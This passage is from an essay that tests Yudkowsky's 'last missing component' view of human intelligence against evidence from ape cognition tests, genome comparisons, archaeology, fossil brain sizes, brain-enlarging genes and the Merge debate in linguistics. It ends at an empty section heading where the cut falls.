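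Guessing also makes some of the differences look smaller than they are. A lucky guess could succeed in nine of the ten physical tasks, compared with two of the six social ones. If a reward is in one of two places, choosing at random scores 50%, so subjects scoring 85% and 61% would know the answer about 70% and 22% of the time.

The children did better than the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allowed that humans might be specialised for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to a rise in general intelligence than a special talent for social life would be.

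### Were the tests fair?

Unlike the apes, the children had a parent in the room, spoken instructions and a tester of their own species. In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) objected that a human tester would handicap apes mainly in the social tasks, where they did badly.

Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of the other differences in procedure should have affected both kinds of task equally. They had also measured how readily each subject approached unfamiliar people and objects, and the children were shyer than the apes. The only experiment they knew of that compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference in how well apes learned.

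The apes' upbringing is harder to dismiss. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, examined nine comparisons of apes and humans, including this one, and found that none had matched the groups' surroundings or relevant experience. In one of the others, children were better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, but two apes raised in human households or similar settings, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, did about as well as the children.

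Two apes are a very small sample, but Tomasello and Call (2008) also noted some evidence that apes raised by humans have more cognitive skills than wild ones in *Assessing the validity of ape-human comparisons*, their defense of research on captive apes. Experience therefore likely explains at least part of the gap in social skills. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that apes have unused brainpower, though the apes' boldness in the temperament test gives no sign that a lack of interest in new things holds them back.

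The children's age matters even more. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts that children and apes will be equal on physical tasks at some age, but not that they will stay equal. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) compared children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. On physical tasks, the two groups did about equally well at two, but by four the children had pulled ahead, while the apes still performed as they had at two. On social tasks, the children were already ahead at two and increased their lead.

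The scores were therefore equal at age two and a half because the two curves happen to be close together at that age. The tests can't show whether the children pulled ahead because they were learning from other people, as the cultural intelligence hypothesis implies, or because human brains go on gaining abilities of every kind for longer.

It is also unclear how well the tests detect large differences. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely similar to those of apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, 2012). Either monkeys and apes differ less than most people suppose, or the tests miss much of what separates them. Similar scores for a toddler and a chimpanzee are therefore weak evidence that their minds are similar.

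### Memory for numbers and reasons for beliefs

In 2007 a chimpanzee seemed to beat university students at a memory test. Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* reports that researchers in Kyoto tested three chimpanzee mothers and their young against nine students. Numerals appeared on a touchscreen, white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in numerical order. When five numerals appeared for 210 milliseconds, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu was right about 79% of the time, far more often than any of the students.

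But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and the students hadn't. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. This removes the evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than humans, but a chimpanzee still did as well as two practised adults on one demanding task.

Estimates of a chimpanzee's working memory, the number of things it can keep in mind while using them, vary widely. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) puts it at one to three items, about the same as a human child of four or five, compared with five to nine for a human adult. Read first proposed the chimpanzee figure after studying how wild chimpanzees crack nuts. But in an experiment its researchers described in The Conversation, chimpanzees had to avoid boxes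 they had already chosen, and the best ones remembered at least four. One young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

The human figure is uncertain too. People can hold about seven items partly by using tricks such as grouping, and some psychologists put the underlying limit at about four. Depending on which estimates are right, human adults can hold several times as many items as chimpanzees or hardly any more. Read and colleagues think the difference made new kinds of reasoning possible, including recursive reasoning, in which one thought contains another. Even a modest increase in memory could have this effect, because someone who can hold only three items will fail at every problem that requires four, and holding one more would make all of those problems possible to solve.

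A more recent study, *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), gave chimpanzees a clue about which box contained a reward, then a clue pointing to a different box. The chimpanzees usually kept their first choice if the new clue was weaker and switched if it was stronger. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes a harder version, in which a chimpanzee heard something rattle in one box and assumed it was an apple. When the experimenter then pulled out a stone, the chimpanzee immediately chose the other box.

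The researchers argue that these chimpanzees were weighing their reasons, though an animal can respond sensibly to evidence without thinking about it. This matters for Yudkowsky's other guess, that the missing component was reflection. If the researchers are right, apes already have some ability to examine their own beliefs, and any change in the human lineage extended that ability. Reflection could still have become much more powerful once it passed some level, but it would not have been a component that apes lacked altogether.

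### What percentage of DNA is the same?

Yudkowsky said humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, while other writers say almost 99%. The higher figure comes from counting only single-letter differences where the two genomes line up, and the lower one from also counting missing and added stretches.

Neither figure covers the whole genome, because geneticists couldn't read the most repetitive parts until recently. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) presents nearly complete genomes for six ape species. It reports that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape's genome either failed to line up with another's or didn't match it one-to-one. This range covers all the apes compared, including distant relatives such as the siamang, a gibbon, so it doesn't provide a new percentage for humans and chimpanzees. Some of the mismatch also reflects the difficulty of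 aligning repetitive DNA. But even the bottom of the range would put the share that matches one-to-one below 88%, so 95% is too high for the whole genome.

The correction matters less than it seems to, because no such percentage can show how many of the changes were important. A 5% difference in a genome of about three billion letters is 150 million letters, which could include one important change or many thousands.

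Most of the differences may have no effect on the mind. Yoo and colleagues found about 460 million letters of one kind of repetitive DNA in gorillas and about 160 million in Bornean orangutans. The difference is about a tenth of a genome, and it has no known connection with how either animal thinks. By contrast, changing a single letter can give a cat extra toes.

Other ways of counting don't make the human genome look especially altered. The human lineage, for example, has only about a fifth as many inversions (stretches of DNA that have flipped around) as its age would predict. A more useful approach is to look for regions that changed unusually fast in humans after staying nearly the same in other apes. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* does this with 20 complete genome sequences, eight from humans and two from each of six other ape species, so that variation within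 a species is less likely to be mistaken for a difference between species. A fast-changing region is only a candidate, and researchers still have to find out what it does.

### Six million years of tools

Yoo and colleagues estimate that the human and chimpanzee lineages split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The table rounds this to six million years and shows how much of that time had passed before some later events.

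| Event | Approximate date (years ago) | Time since the split that had already passed |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known stone tools | 3.3 million | 45% |
| Stone tools become much more complex | 600,000 | 90% |
| Earliest *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 95% |
| Supposed revolution in behaviour | 50,000 | 99.2% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 99.8% |
| Writing | 5,000 | 99.9% |

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, compared how complicated stone tools were to make over the whole period from which tools survive. Bownds (2024), in *Cumulative human culture began ~600,000 years ago, during the Middle Pleistocene*, quotes their finding that tools "remained simple" until about 600,000 years ago, in the Middle Pleistocene (about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago). After that, toolmakers increasingly used methods that one person would have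 been unlikely to invent alone, which suggests cumulative culture (knowledge that builds up over generations).

Regular use of fire seems to belong to the same broad period. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) notes that the Middle Pleistocene has consistent evidence of controlled fire and hearths, as well as log structures built with handled stone blades. Older traces of fire are more scattered.

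A threshold would produce a long period of little change followed by a rapid rise, but so would a feedback loop without a threshold, since knowledge that helps people learn more grows slowly at first and faster later. The archaeological record is also biased toward this pattern. Wood, skins and plant fibre rot, so most of what early toolmakers made has vanished, and more has survived from recent times. Tools are also evidence only of what people did, which may be less than they could have done, so the people who began to make complicated tools 600,000 years ago may have been no more intelligent than their great-grandparents.

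### Was there a revolution 50,000 years ago?

Yudkowsky's evidence for a sudden change came from a much more recent period. He pointed to the Cro-Magnons, the early *Homo sapiens* of Europe, who left cave paintings, ornaments, flutes and finely made tools of bone and antler. Little in the older European archaeological record resembles these.

The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a mutation about 50,000 years ago reorganised the brain, perhaps by making fully modern language possible, and that the people who carried it then spread out of Africa. This would be very close to a case of one missing component producing a large jump in intelligence. But skulls had already reached their modern size by then, and a change in the brain's wiring would have left no mark on them, so fossils can't easily confirm or refute the idea.

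Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in 2000, in *The Revolution That Wasn't*, that archaeologists had mistaken what happened in Europe for what happened to the whole species. In Africa, people were making blades, using pigments, carrying stone over long distances and hunting in specialised ways long before 50,000 years ago. These practices appeared at different times and places over more than 200,000 years. They seem to appear all at once in Europe because people who already had them moved there.

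Klein objected that many of the early African examples were rare or poorly dated. Archaeologists have since found more examples. Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will's 2023 review of the African evidence, *The Revolution That Still Isn't*, found no point at which a complete package of modern behaviour appeared. Innovations turned up in different regions at different times, and some disappeared again. Scerri and Will also doubted that changes in the brain explain the pattern.

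Genetic evidence also counts against a late mutation. Some populations in southern Africa began to separate from the ancestors of other living people well over 100,000 years ago, and their descendants have the same capacity for language and the same abilities as everyone else. A mutation that first appeared 50,000 years ago would have had to spread into all of these populations after they had separated.

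The Cro-Magnons are therefore poor evidence for a final genetic change. The increase in tool complexity 600,000 years ago is a better candidate for a turning point, but it came before *Homo sapiens* existed, and possibly before our ancestors separated from those of the Neanderthals. If it came before that separation, at least two kinds of human crossed whatever threshold there was, and one of them later died out.

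### The missing relatives

Every other species on the human side of the split is extinct, including *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals. This would make the gap look wide even if intelligence had increased in small steps. Suppose ten species score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 on an intelligence test. If only the lowest and highest scorers survive, the closest living relatives will be 90 points apart, although each species scored only 10 points above the one before.

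The chimpanzee lineage has been evolving for as long as ours since the two split, so a comparison between the species covers about twelve million years of change, counting both branches. Most researchers think the common ancestor was more like a chimpanzee than like a person, but comparing living animals can't directly show how much of the gap opened on the human side.

Groups that were only slightly better at competing for food and land may have driven the intermediate species extinct. As each group replaced its closest rivals, the distance to its nearest surviving relative would have grown, even though no group was far ahead of the one it replaced.

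A comparison of living species can't distinguish a smooth series from a jump, so none of this shows that the series was smooth. Fossils and tools can help, since they come from the missing species. Fossil skulls record a long increase in brain size, and the tools record a long plateau followed by a rise, though neither measures thought directly.

### Is six million years a short time?

Someone who believes in a threshold can reply that six million years is about 1% of the history of animals, and that no other lineage did anything comparable in a similar span. The apes' test scores give this some support. Yoo and colleagues estimate that the orangutan lineage split from the one leading to humans and chimpanzees between 18.2 and 19.6 million years ago, about three times as long ago as humans and chimpanzees split from each other. Yet chimpanzees scored only 9 points more than orangutans on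 physical tasks and 3 points more on social ones, while toddlers and chimpanzees differed by 38 points on the social tasks. The test conditions probably exaggerate this contrast, because they were similar for the two kinds of ape but different for the children. They are unlikely to explain all of it, though, so something does seem to have changed unusually fast on the human branch.

A fast change can still involve many steps. At 25 years per generation, six million years is about 240,000 generations. The threshold trait in the earlier example went from rare to nearly universal in about 465 generations of gradual change, so there was time for hundreds of such shifts, one after another. Although six million years is a small part of the history of life, it is long compared with the time natural selection needs to change many genes a little. The date of the split therefore doesn't favour one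 missing component over many ordinary improvements.

### One person and a whole society

The other part of the reply is that the practical difference is enormous, whatever the test results. The opening post of the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that greater intelligence doesn't usually make such a difference. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than leopards, but they don't control the leopards' future, and leopards sometimes kill them. If power rose smoothly with intelligence, we would expect chimpanzees to dominate less intelligent animals at least to some degree. They don't, so the post suggests that a qualitative divide separates humans from other animals.

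Several people in the discussion attribute the gap to accumulated knowledge. Most people can learn arithmetic with Arabic numerals, but few would have invented the numerals. One participant quotes the writer David Chapman, who argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, until technology began to build up. Chapman is right that most of the growth in human power is recent. People have farmed for only about 0.2% of the time since their lineage split from that of chimpanzees, and written for less than 0.1%. But he understates the power of early humans. Long before farming, people with fire, clothing and hunting weapons had settled in deserts, tropical forests and the Arctic, while wild chimpanzees have never lived outside equatorial Africa.

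Writing, metals and space travel all came after human brains had reached their modern size, and there is little sign that individuals became much more intelligent during that time. A person born 50,000 years ago and brought up today could probably learn to fly a spacecraft. In their own time, the same person could not have built a wheelbarrow without first inventing the wheel. Nearly all of the technological progress from wheelbarrows to spacecraft therefore reflects differences between societies. A missing component in the individual mind would only have to explain the difference between a chimpanzee and a person of 50,000 years ago, including that person's ability to learn what others already knew.

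## Brain growth and the genes behind it

A person of 50,000 years ago had a brain more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's, which is the most obvious physical difference between them. Size is therefore a natural first candidate for the missing component. It is also the easiest to trace through extinct hominins, the species on the human side of the split, because the inside of a skull shows how large the brain was. A skull shows much less about the brain's finer organisation, as *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* points out.

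| Hominin | Approximate date (years ago) | Brain volume (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | before 4 million | 350 |
| *Australopithecus* | 4 to 2 million | 450 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 million | 600 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.8 million to 100,000 | 950 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 | 1,350–1,500 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 to the present | 1,350–1,500 |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 | 465–610 |
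| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 to 50,000 | 430 |

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives the first figure, and *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives those for *Australopithecus* and the last four species. The other two are typical averages. A chimpanzee's brain is about 400 ml, so hominin brains stayed close to ape size for roughly half the time since the split. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from the Indonesian island of Flores, made stone tools with a brain no larger than that of *Australopithecus*, so volume alone is an unreliable guide to ability.

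### Gradual growth or steps?

In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, Du, Zipkin and colleagues compared six patterns of change in brain volume, using skulls between 3.2 million and 500,000 years old. A steady increase fitted best by far, better than the single jump between two flat periods that would be expected if one late change had enlarged the brain. Growth within existing lineages accounted for 88% of the increase if the fossils belong to few species, and 64% if they belong to many. The rest came from the appearance of larger-brained species and the disappearance of smaller-brained ones.

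*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) used 285 skulls and repeated each analysis a thousand times with different dates, body weights and family trees. It found that brains grew relative to body weight within species, and grew faster in later species. The number of times a lineage had split had no significant effect on brain size, which counts against the idea that new species arrived with suddenly enlarged brains.

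In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) found that brain size grew in steps instead. He combined 233 skulls from fourteen earlier studies and averaged them over periods of 100,000 years. Brain size barely changed until 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, levelled off until 700,000, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. The last phase began shortly before stone tools became much more complex. The boundaries between the phases are uncertain by several hundred thousand years. Even the shorter period of growth lasted about 20,000 generations, so neither resembles the single duplication that let bacteria eat citrate.

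The growth was also slow for natural selection. Gingerich's long-term trend adds up to about 13 standard deviations over 127,600 generations. In the earlier example of a threshold trait, the rate of change was a hundredth of a standard deviation per generation. At that rate, the same growth would take about 1,330 generations, or 33,000 years.

Du and colleagues made a similar comparison. Under constant selection, a trait should grow over $t$ generations by a factor of

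$$(1 + \beta e)^t$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of selection and $e$ is how readily the trait responds to it. They set $\beta$ at 0.28, a typical value from other studies, and $e$ at 0.00006, an estimate from modern humans. Over 300,000 years, or about 11,100 generations, the brain should then grow by a factor of 1.2. Ten such periods in a row would enlarge it about sixfold, but in three million years it only roughly tripled. They infer that selection favoured larger brains in bursts, separated by pauses, on a scale too fine for the fossils to show. A mutation that enlarged the brain by a tenth could easily hide in such a record, but one that tripled it could not.

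Brain growth has since stopped. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a slight decrease within the last 10,000 years, which include nearly all of the history of farming and the entire history of writing.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Brains of the same volume can contain very different numbers of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count them by dissolving brain tissue into a liquid full of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that come from neurons, and counting a sample. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported an average of about 86 billion neurons in four human brains. About 16 billion were in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer important for perception, planning and language. Most of the others were in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement.

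She also found that primate brains pack neurons unusually densely. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are also larger, while the same increase makes a primate brain only about 11 times as heavy. Her formula for primates predicts about 93 billion neurons in a brain of 1.5 kilograms, which is close to the human count, so the human brain is about the size expected of a primate brain for its neuron count.

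Yudkowsky also thinks that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and some small adjustments. He argues that genes that depend on one another have to spread in sequence, so a few hundred thousand generations could produce many independent adjustments but not a complicated new organ.

If only the number of neurons changed, evolution added no new component. There could still have been a threshold, such as a number of neurons above which a brain can learn a language. But the same number of neurons can do different things, and human brains differ from ape brains in more than size.

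Human brains are wired differently from those of chimpanzees and macaques. In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues compared brain scans of the three species and found that a bundle of fibres connecting regions involved in language extended much further into the side of the brain in humans.

Human brains also develop more slowly. A human newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, compared with about two fifths in chimpanzees. The fatty insulation around nerve fibres in the cortex is largely complete by sexual maturity in chimpanzees but still growing in early adulthood in humans. This gives experience more time to shape the brain.

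Differences in cell types seem to be smaller. In 2022, a Yale-led team compared part of the prefrontal cortex in humans, chimpanzees, macaques and marmosets. All four species shared 109 of the 114 cell types the team found. One of the other five, a kind of immune cell, appeared only in humans.

Some of these differences may result from size, since a larger brain takes longer to build and needs longer connections. Comparing living species can't show which changes came first.

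An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, which is a problem for explaining intelligence by a simple neuron count. Herculano-Houzel answers that about 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which leaves 5.6 billion in the cortex, about a third of the human number. But another group estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a human. It used a different counting method, so the comparison is inexact. Still, either pilot whales are far more intelligent than anyone has shown, or a large number of cortical neurons isn't enough for high intelligence. Whales also have no hands and can't make fire, which would limit what even a very intelligent whale could achieve.

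### Genes that enlarge the brain

Cortical neurons come from progenitor cells, which multiply before birth and then turn into neurons. If every progenitor divided one more time first, the cortex would have twice as many neurons, and about 1.6 extra rounds of division would triple the number, since $2^{1.6} \approx 3$. Real development is more complicated, but a gene that keeps progenitors dividing a little longer could greatly enlarge the brain without any new design.

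The best-studied candidate is *ARHGAP11B*. *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion* (2015) identified it among 56 genes that are active in human progenitors and have no counterpart in mice. *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* explains that it arose about 5 million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene, and that a later mutation gave its protein a new ending. Only the mutated version increases the number of basal progenitors, which contribute heavily to the growth of the human cortex, so this effect required at least two genetic changes. *The Gliocentric Brain* notes that Neanderthals and Denisovans (another extinct human group) also had the gene, which means it is older than our species.

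The most direct comparison with apes comes from Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022), in *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*. Organoids are pieces of brain-like tissue, a few millimetres across, grown from stem cells. Two days after the team added the gene to progenitors in chimpanzee organoids, the share of basal progenitors among the treated cells and their descendants had doubled, an increase of about ten percentage points. Blocking the gene's protein in human organoids reduced basal progenitors to the chimpanzee level. These results are striking for one gene, but doubling the share of basal progenitors after two days does not mean the brain would grow twice as large, and organoids cannot show how the gene affects behaviour.

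In marmosets, which are small monkeys, the gene produced a larger cortex with extra neurons in its upper layers. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* adds that the cortex developed folds at a stage when it is normally smooth. The researchers studied only fetuses, partly for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved.

Xing, Kubik-Zahorodna and colleagues raised mice with the gene and found that the larger cortex lasted into adulthood, as reported in *Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice leads to neocortex expansion*. *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter*, an account by MPI-CBG, the institute that led the work, describes a test in which water was available in only one corner of the cage, and the corner changed every day. Mice with the gene made fewer mistakes in finding the water. They were also less anxious, which makes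 it harder to attribute their behaviour to intelligence alone. At most, the gene made them somewhat better at something mice can already do.

The gene's effect depends on what else is present, as with the citrate mutation in bacteria. In ferrets, it increased a more primate-like kind of progenitor than it did in mice. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* that it also prolonged the production of neurons. Having many such progenitors isn't enough by itself to produce a large, folded cortex. According to *Coordinated neural progenitor adaptations contribute to primate neocortical downscaling*, ordinary marmosets have about as large a share of them as other primates, yet their cortex stays small and mostly smooth. Their progenitors have less time to multiply, and the cells' simpler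 shape may also limit how often they divide.

The *NOTCH2NL* genes look more like Yudkowsky's last gear. They began as a partial copy of the gene *NOTCH2*. Chimpanzees and gorillas also have the partial copy, but it doesn't work in them. Between 3 and 4 million years ago, DNA from *NOTCH2* seems to have repaired the copy in the human lineage, which later gained several working versions. Two teams published experiments on these genes in 2018, though neither tested behaviour. One team removed the genes from human brain organoids, which then made neurons too early and stayed smaller. The other added a *NOTCH2NL* gene to human neural progenitor cells, which then multiplied for longer and produced more neurons.

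People who lack the stretch of chromosome containing these genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones. Both groups have a higher risk of developmental and psychiatric disorders. Other genes there may contribute to these effects. There is no sign that an extra copy makes people more intelligent.

*TKTL1* attracted attention because it might distinguish modern humans from Neanderthals, whose version of its protein differs from the usual modern one by a single amino acid. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues added each version to the brains of mouse embryos, and only the modern one increased basal progenitors. They also edited human organoids to carry the older version, and these produced fewer basal progenitors. Roberto Herai, Katerina Semendeferi and Alysson Muotri objected the next year that some living people carry the older version with no apparent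 ill effects. Pinson and her colleagues defended their experiments, but the objection is a serious problem for any claim that this change made modern minds possible. The change also wasn't needed for a large brain, since Neanderthals' brains were as large as ours.

Other differences are in enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase the activity of a gene. The human version of an enhancer called *HARE5* differs from the chimpanzee version by only four DNA letters. In 2025 Debra Silver's laboratory at Duke University replaced the mouse version with the human one, and the mice grew brains about 6.5% larger. Activity in different regions of the cortex also became more independent, but this isn't evidence that the mice could learn more. Another group reported the same year that mice without an enhancer called *HAR123* were worse at adjusting when a learned rule changed. Removing the enhancer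 doesn't show what the human version adds.

A gene can also affect brain development without making the brain larger. *Malformations of Human Neocortex in Development* mentions macaques with the human version of *MCPH1*, whose brains matured slowly, as human brains do. The researchers who made them reported better short-term memory but no increase in brain size. They tested only a handful of animals, so the result needs repeating.

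None of these changes acts like a missing component. They mostly adjust how many cells the brain makes and when, and where researchers have looked for improvements in behaviour, they have found modest ones. If each change enlarged the brain by 6.5%, as *HARE5* did in mice, about 18 changes would triple its size. The real changes surely varied in size and depended on one another, but this estimate fits the gradual brain growth seen in fossils.

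However, these experiments could easily fail to detect a missing component, because Yudkowsky's last gear would have a large effect only in a mind that was otherwise nearly complete, and a mouse's mind isn't. The obvious test would be to raise apes with human genes, which would be very hard to justify. The experiments so far show that single genes can affect brain size considerably, but they don't show what those genes would do to an ape's mind.

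### What did the extra brain bring?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky also uses brain growth to argue that the benefits of more and better thinking had not started to fall off sharply before evolution reached the human level. This argument doesn't need a missing component. If it is right, there is no particular reason to expect the benefits to fall off just above the human level, and an AI that could improve its own design or use more computing power might gain a great deal.

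The argument starts from the idea that natural selection should tend to divide an animal's energy among its organs so that a little more would bring the same benefit in any of them. If a mutation lets the brain do the same work with less energy, and extra thinking is worth little, the brain should shrink and leave the energy for other organs, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. But hominin brains grew, so better designs must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, just as cheaper light can lead people to spend more on lighting.

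He also considers how long evolution took, which by his dates was 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been much longer. He admits that these species names are just convenient labels in the fossil record, and that selection for intelligence probably became stronger, which would have sped up the later stages. But he adds that each mutation must still have brought a reasonable benefit, since mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread.

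Yudkowsky cautions against attributing too much of this to brain size. Among living people, brain size has a correlation of only about 0.3 with measured IQ, and part of that may come from childhood nutrition and health. The mathematician John von Neumann had far more than twice the scientific output of an average person, but his brain wasn't twice as large. People whose brains are 25% larger than average aren't superintelligent.

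The return is hard to estimate partly because people usually judge it by outcomes, such as technology, to which size, design and culture all contributed. Yudkowsky compares this to an investment portfolio that gained 20% in a year, where a larger contribution from stocks means a smaller one from bonds. If human achievements are a thousand times those of chimpanzees on some scale, and the contributions multiply, a fourfold larger brain might have combined with a fiftyfold improvement in design and a fivefold contribution from culture, or with a fivefold improvement in design and a fiftyfold contribution from culture. Better design would account for most of the total only in the first case. Size, design and culture also changed together, and each may have increased the value of the others. Püschel and colleagues note that accelerating brain growth fits a feedback loop of this kind.

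The energy argument avoids this difficulty because it concerns offspring, not technology. But brains could also have grown for reasons unrelated to their design. Meat and cooked food provide more energy for less digestion, and if energy became easier to obtain, brains could grow even while each additional gram brought less benefit. Competition could have had a similar effect. If the slightly cleverer of two rivals wins the mate or the argument, a small advantage in thinking can lead to many more offspring. Yudkowsky concedes that runaway sexual selection would inflate the returns in this way, and that an AI trying to solve a scientific problem wouldn't gain as much from being only slightly better.

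Hominin brains might have grown without selection for larger brains. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) describes a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, brain size increases because it is genetically linked to the later development of egg-producing follicles in the ovaries, which selection favours directly. The link arises only under certain conditions, including a difficult environment and what seems to be cumulative culture. The model can't establish that this happened, but it shows that brain growth alone doesn't prove that larger brains gave a net advantage.

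Yudkowsky's most secure conclusion is that going from *Australopithecus* to modern humans did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size. He takes this as evidence against the view that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware. But the brain grew fourfold, which is only two doublings. If each doubling added the same amount of ability, two doublings could still have added a great deal, and a third equal gain would require a brain eight times the original size. Nobody can tell from the fossils whether the gains were equal or grew with each doubling, because there is no scale for measuring the intelligence of *Homo erectus*.

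## Language and the one-mutation hypothesis

The most explicit scientific claim that one late change made the human mind is about language. In *Why Only Us* (2016), the linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick argue that human grammar rests on a single operation, called Merge, and that one mutation gave it to one person some time before humans left Africa. Brain size plays little part in their account. Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and Berwick (2014) point out in *How Could Language Have Evolved?* that nobody has shown brain size to be relevant to whether an extinct species had language.

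Merge takes two items and makes a set of them. It turns *the* and *apples* into {the, apples}. That set counts as a single item, so Merge can combine it with *ate* to make {ate, {the, apples}}. Adding *Ann* gives *Ann ate the apples*, and a speaker can go on to *Bob thinks Ann ate the apples* and *Carol knows Bob thinks Ann ate the apples*. Someone who knew 1,000 words and could combine any two, but only once, would have at most 499,500 pairs. If they could also combine the results, there would be no upper limit, because any expression could become part of a longer one.

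Merge also groups words, so *small dog house* can mean a small house for dogs, {small, {dog, house}}, or a house for small dogs, {{small, dog}, house}. An animal that only strung three signals together couldn't make this distinction.

Berwick and Chomsky's main argument for a single step is that Merge could not have existed in a partial form. A mind either can apply the operation to its own results or it can't, and they write that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". *The Social Origin of the Concept of Truth* quotes a passage in which Chomsky imagines a rewiring of the brain in one individual, "call him Prometheus". Prometheus would have had nobody to talk to, so Chomsky holds that Merge first helped with private thought.

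Bolhuis and colleagues add two pieces of evidence. The earliest undisputed symbolic objects, such as pierced shell beads, are about 100,000 years old, much younger than *Homo sapiens*. And children from any population can learn any language, so the ability seems not to have changed since it appeared. But this uniformity shows only that the ability was complete before living populations separated, not that it arose quickly. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* reports that supporters of the one-step view consider 80,000 years ago the most likely approximate date for the change. That is too late to explain the shared ability, because populations in southern Africa had already begun to separate from everyone else.

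Merge looks a lot like Yudkowsky's last gear, since Bolhuis and colleagues presume that nearly all the other machinery for language is older than our species. For example, mammals in general may be able to hear the difference between *b* and *p*. But Bolhuis and colleagues list three things that were missing: Merge, a way to turn its results into speech or signs, and word-like concepts for it to combine.

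### Can there be half of Merge?

In November 2019 *PLoS Biology* published a critique of this argument, *Language evolution and complexity considerations* (Martins and Boeckx, 2019), together with a reply. The critique calls the argument the "no half-Merge fallacy". It relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a mind computes, the procedure it uses and the way a brain carries out that procedure. Merge describes what the mind computes. A linguist can write it in one line, but a brain might still need many genes and circuits to do it. Martins and Boeckx argue that the same reasoning would require a single mutation for walking on two legs, because half-bipedalism is just as hard to imagine. They also know of no case in which one mutation produced a new behaviour.

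Threshold traits support the view that an all-or-nothing ability need not come from a single mutation. A yeast cell either divides or doesn't, but which it does depends on enzyme activity that varies continuously. Similarly, an individual might either have or lack Merge, the operation that combines two linguistic elements into one, with many genes determining which.

Martins and Boeckx also sketched a two-step history based on two uses of Merge. External Merge combines separate items, as in {the, apples}. Internal Merge takes a piece of an expression and combines it with the whole. In *Guess what boys eat*, *what* belongs after *eat*, as *apples* would, but a copy of it appears at the front of the clause. They suggested that external Merge came first and allowed one phrase to sit inside another, as in *the cat the dog chased escaped*, and that internal Merge came later and allowed the links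 between words to cross, as in some Swiss German sentences. Crossing links require more memory.

Berwick and Chomsky (2019) answered this well in *All or nothing*. Internal and external Merge are each Merge plus a restriction on what it may combine, so evolving them separately would be more complicated than evolving Merge itself. The sentence *Where are you going* needs internal Merge even though none of its links cross. The ranking of grammars that Martins and Boeckx used applies to ordered strings of words, but the sets that Merge makes have no order.

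But they agreed with their critics on the main point. They accepted that a simple operation need not have evolved in few steps, called it a fallacy to infer few steps from simplicity, and said they had never made that inference. They also agreed that many steps came before Merge. This is hard to reconcile with the line about infinite yield. They still argued that set formation has no parts that could evolve separately, and that anyone who proposes a longer history needs evidence for the extra steps.

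But the exchange barely addressed what may be the most important kind of half-Merge. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* objects that linguists use the word "Merge" for several separable properties: that it joins exactly two things, that it can apply to its own results, and that it can move phrases. An animal could have only the first property, in which case it would join two signals but could not combine the result with anything else.

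### One large mutation or many smaller ones

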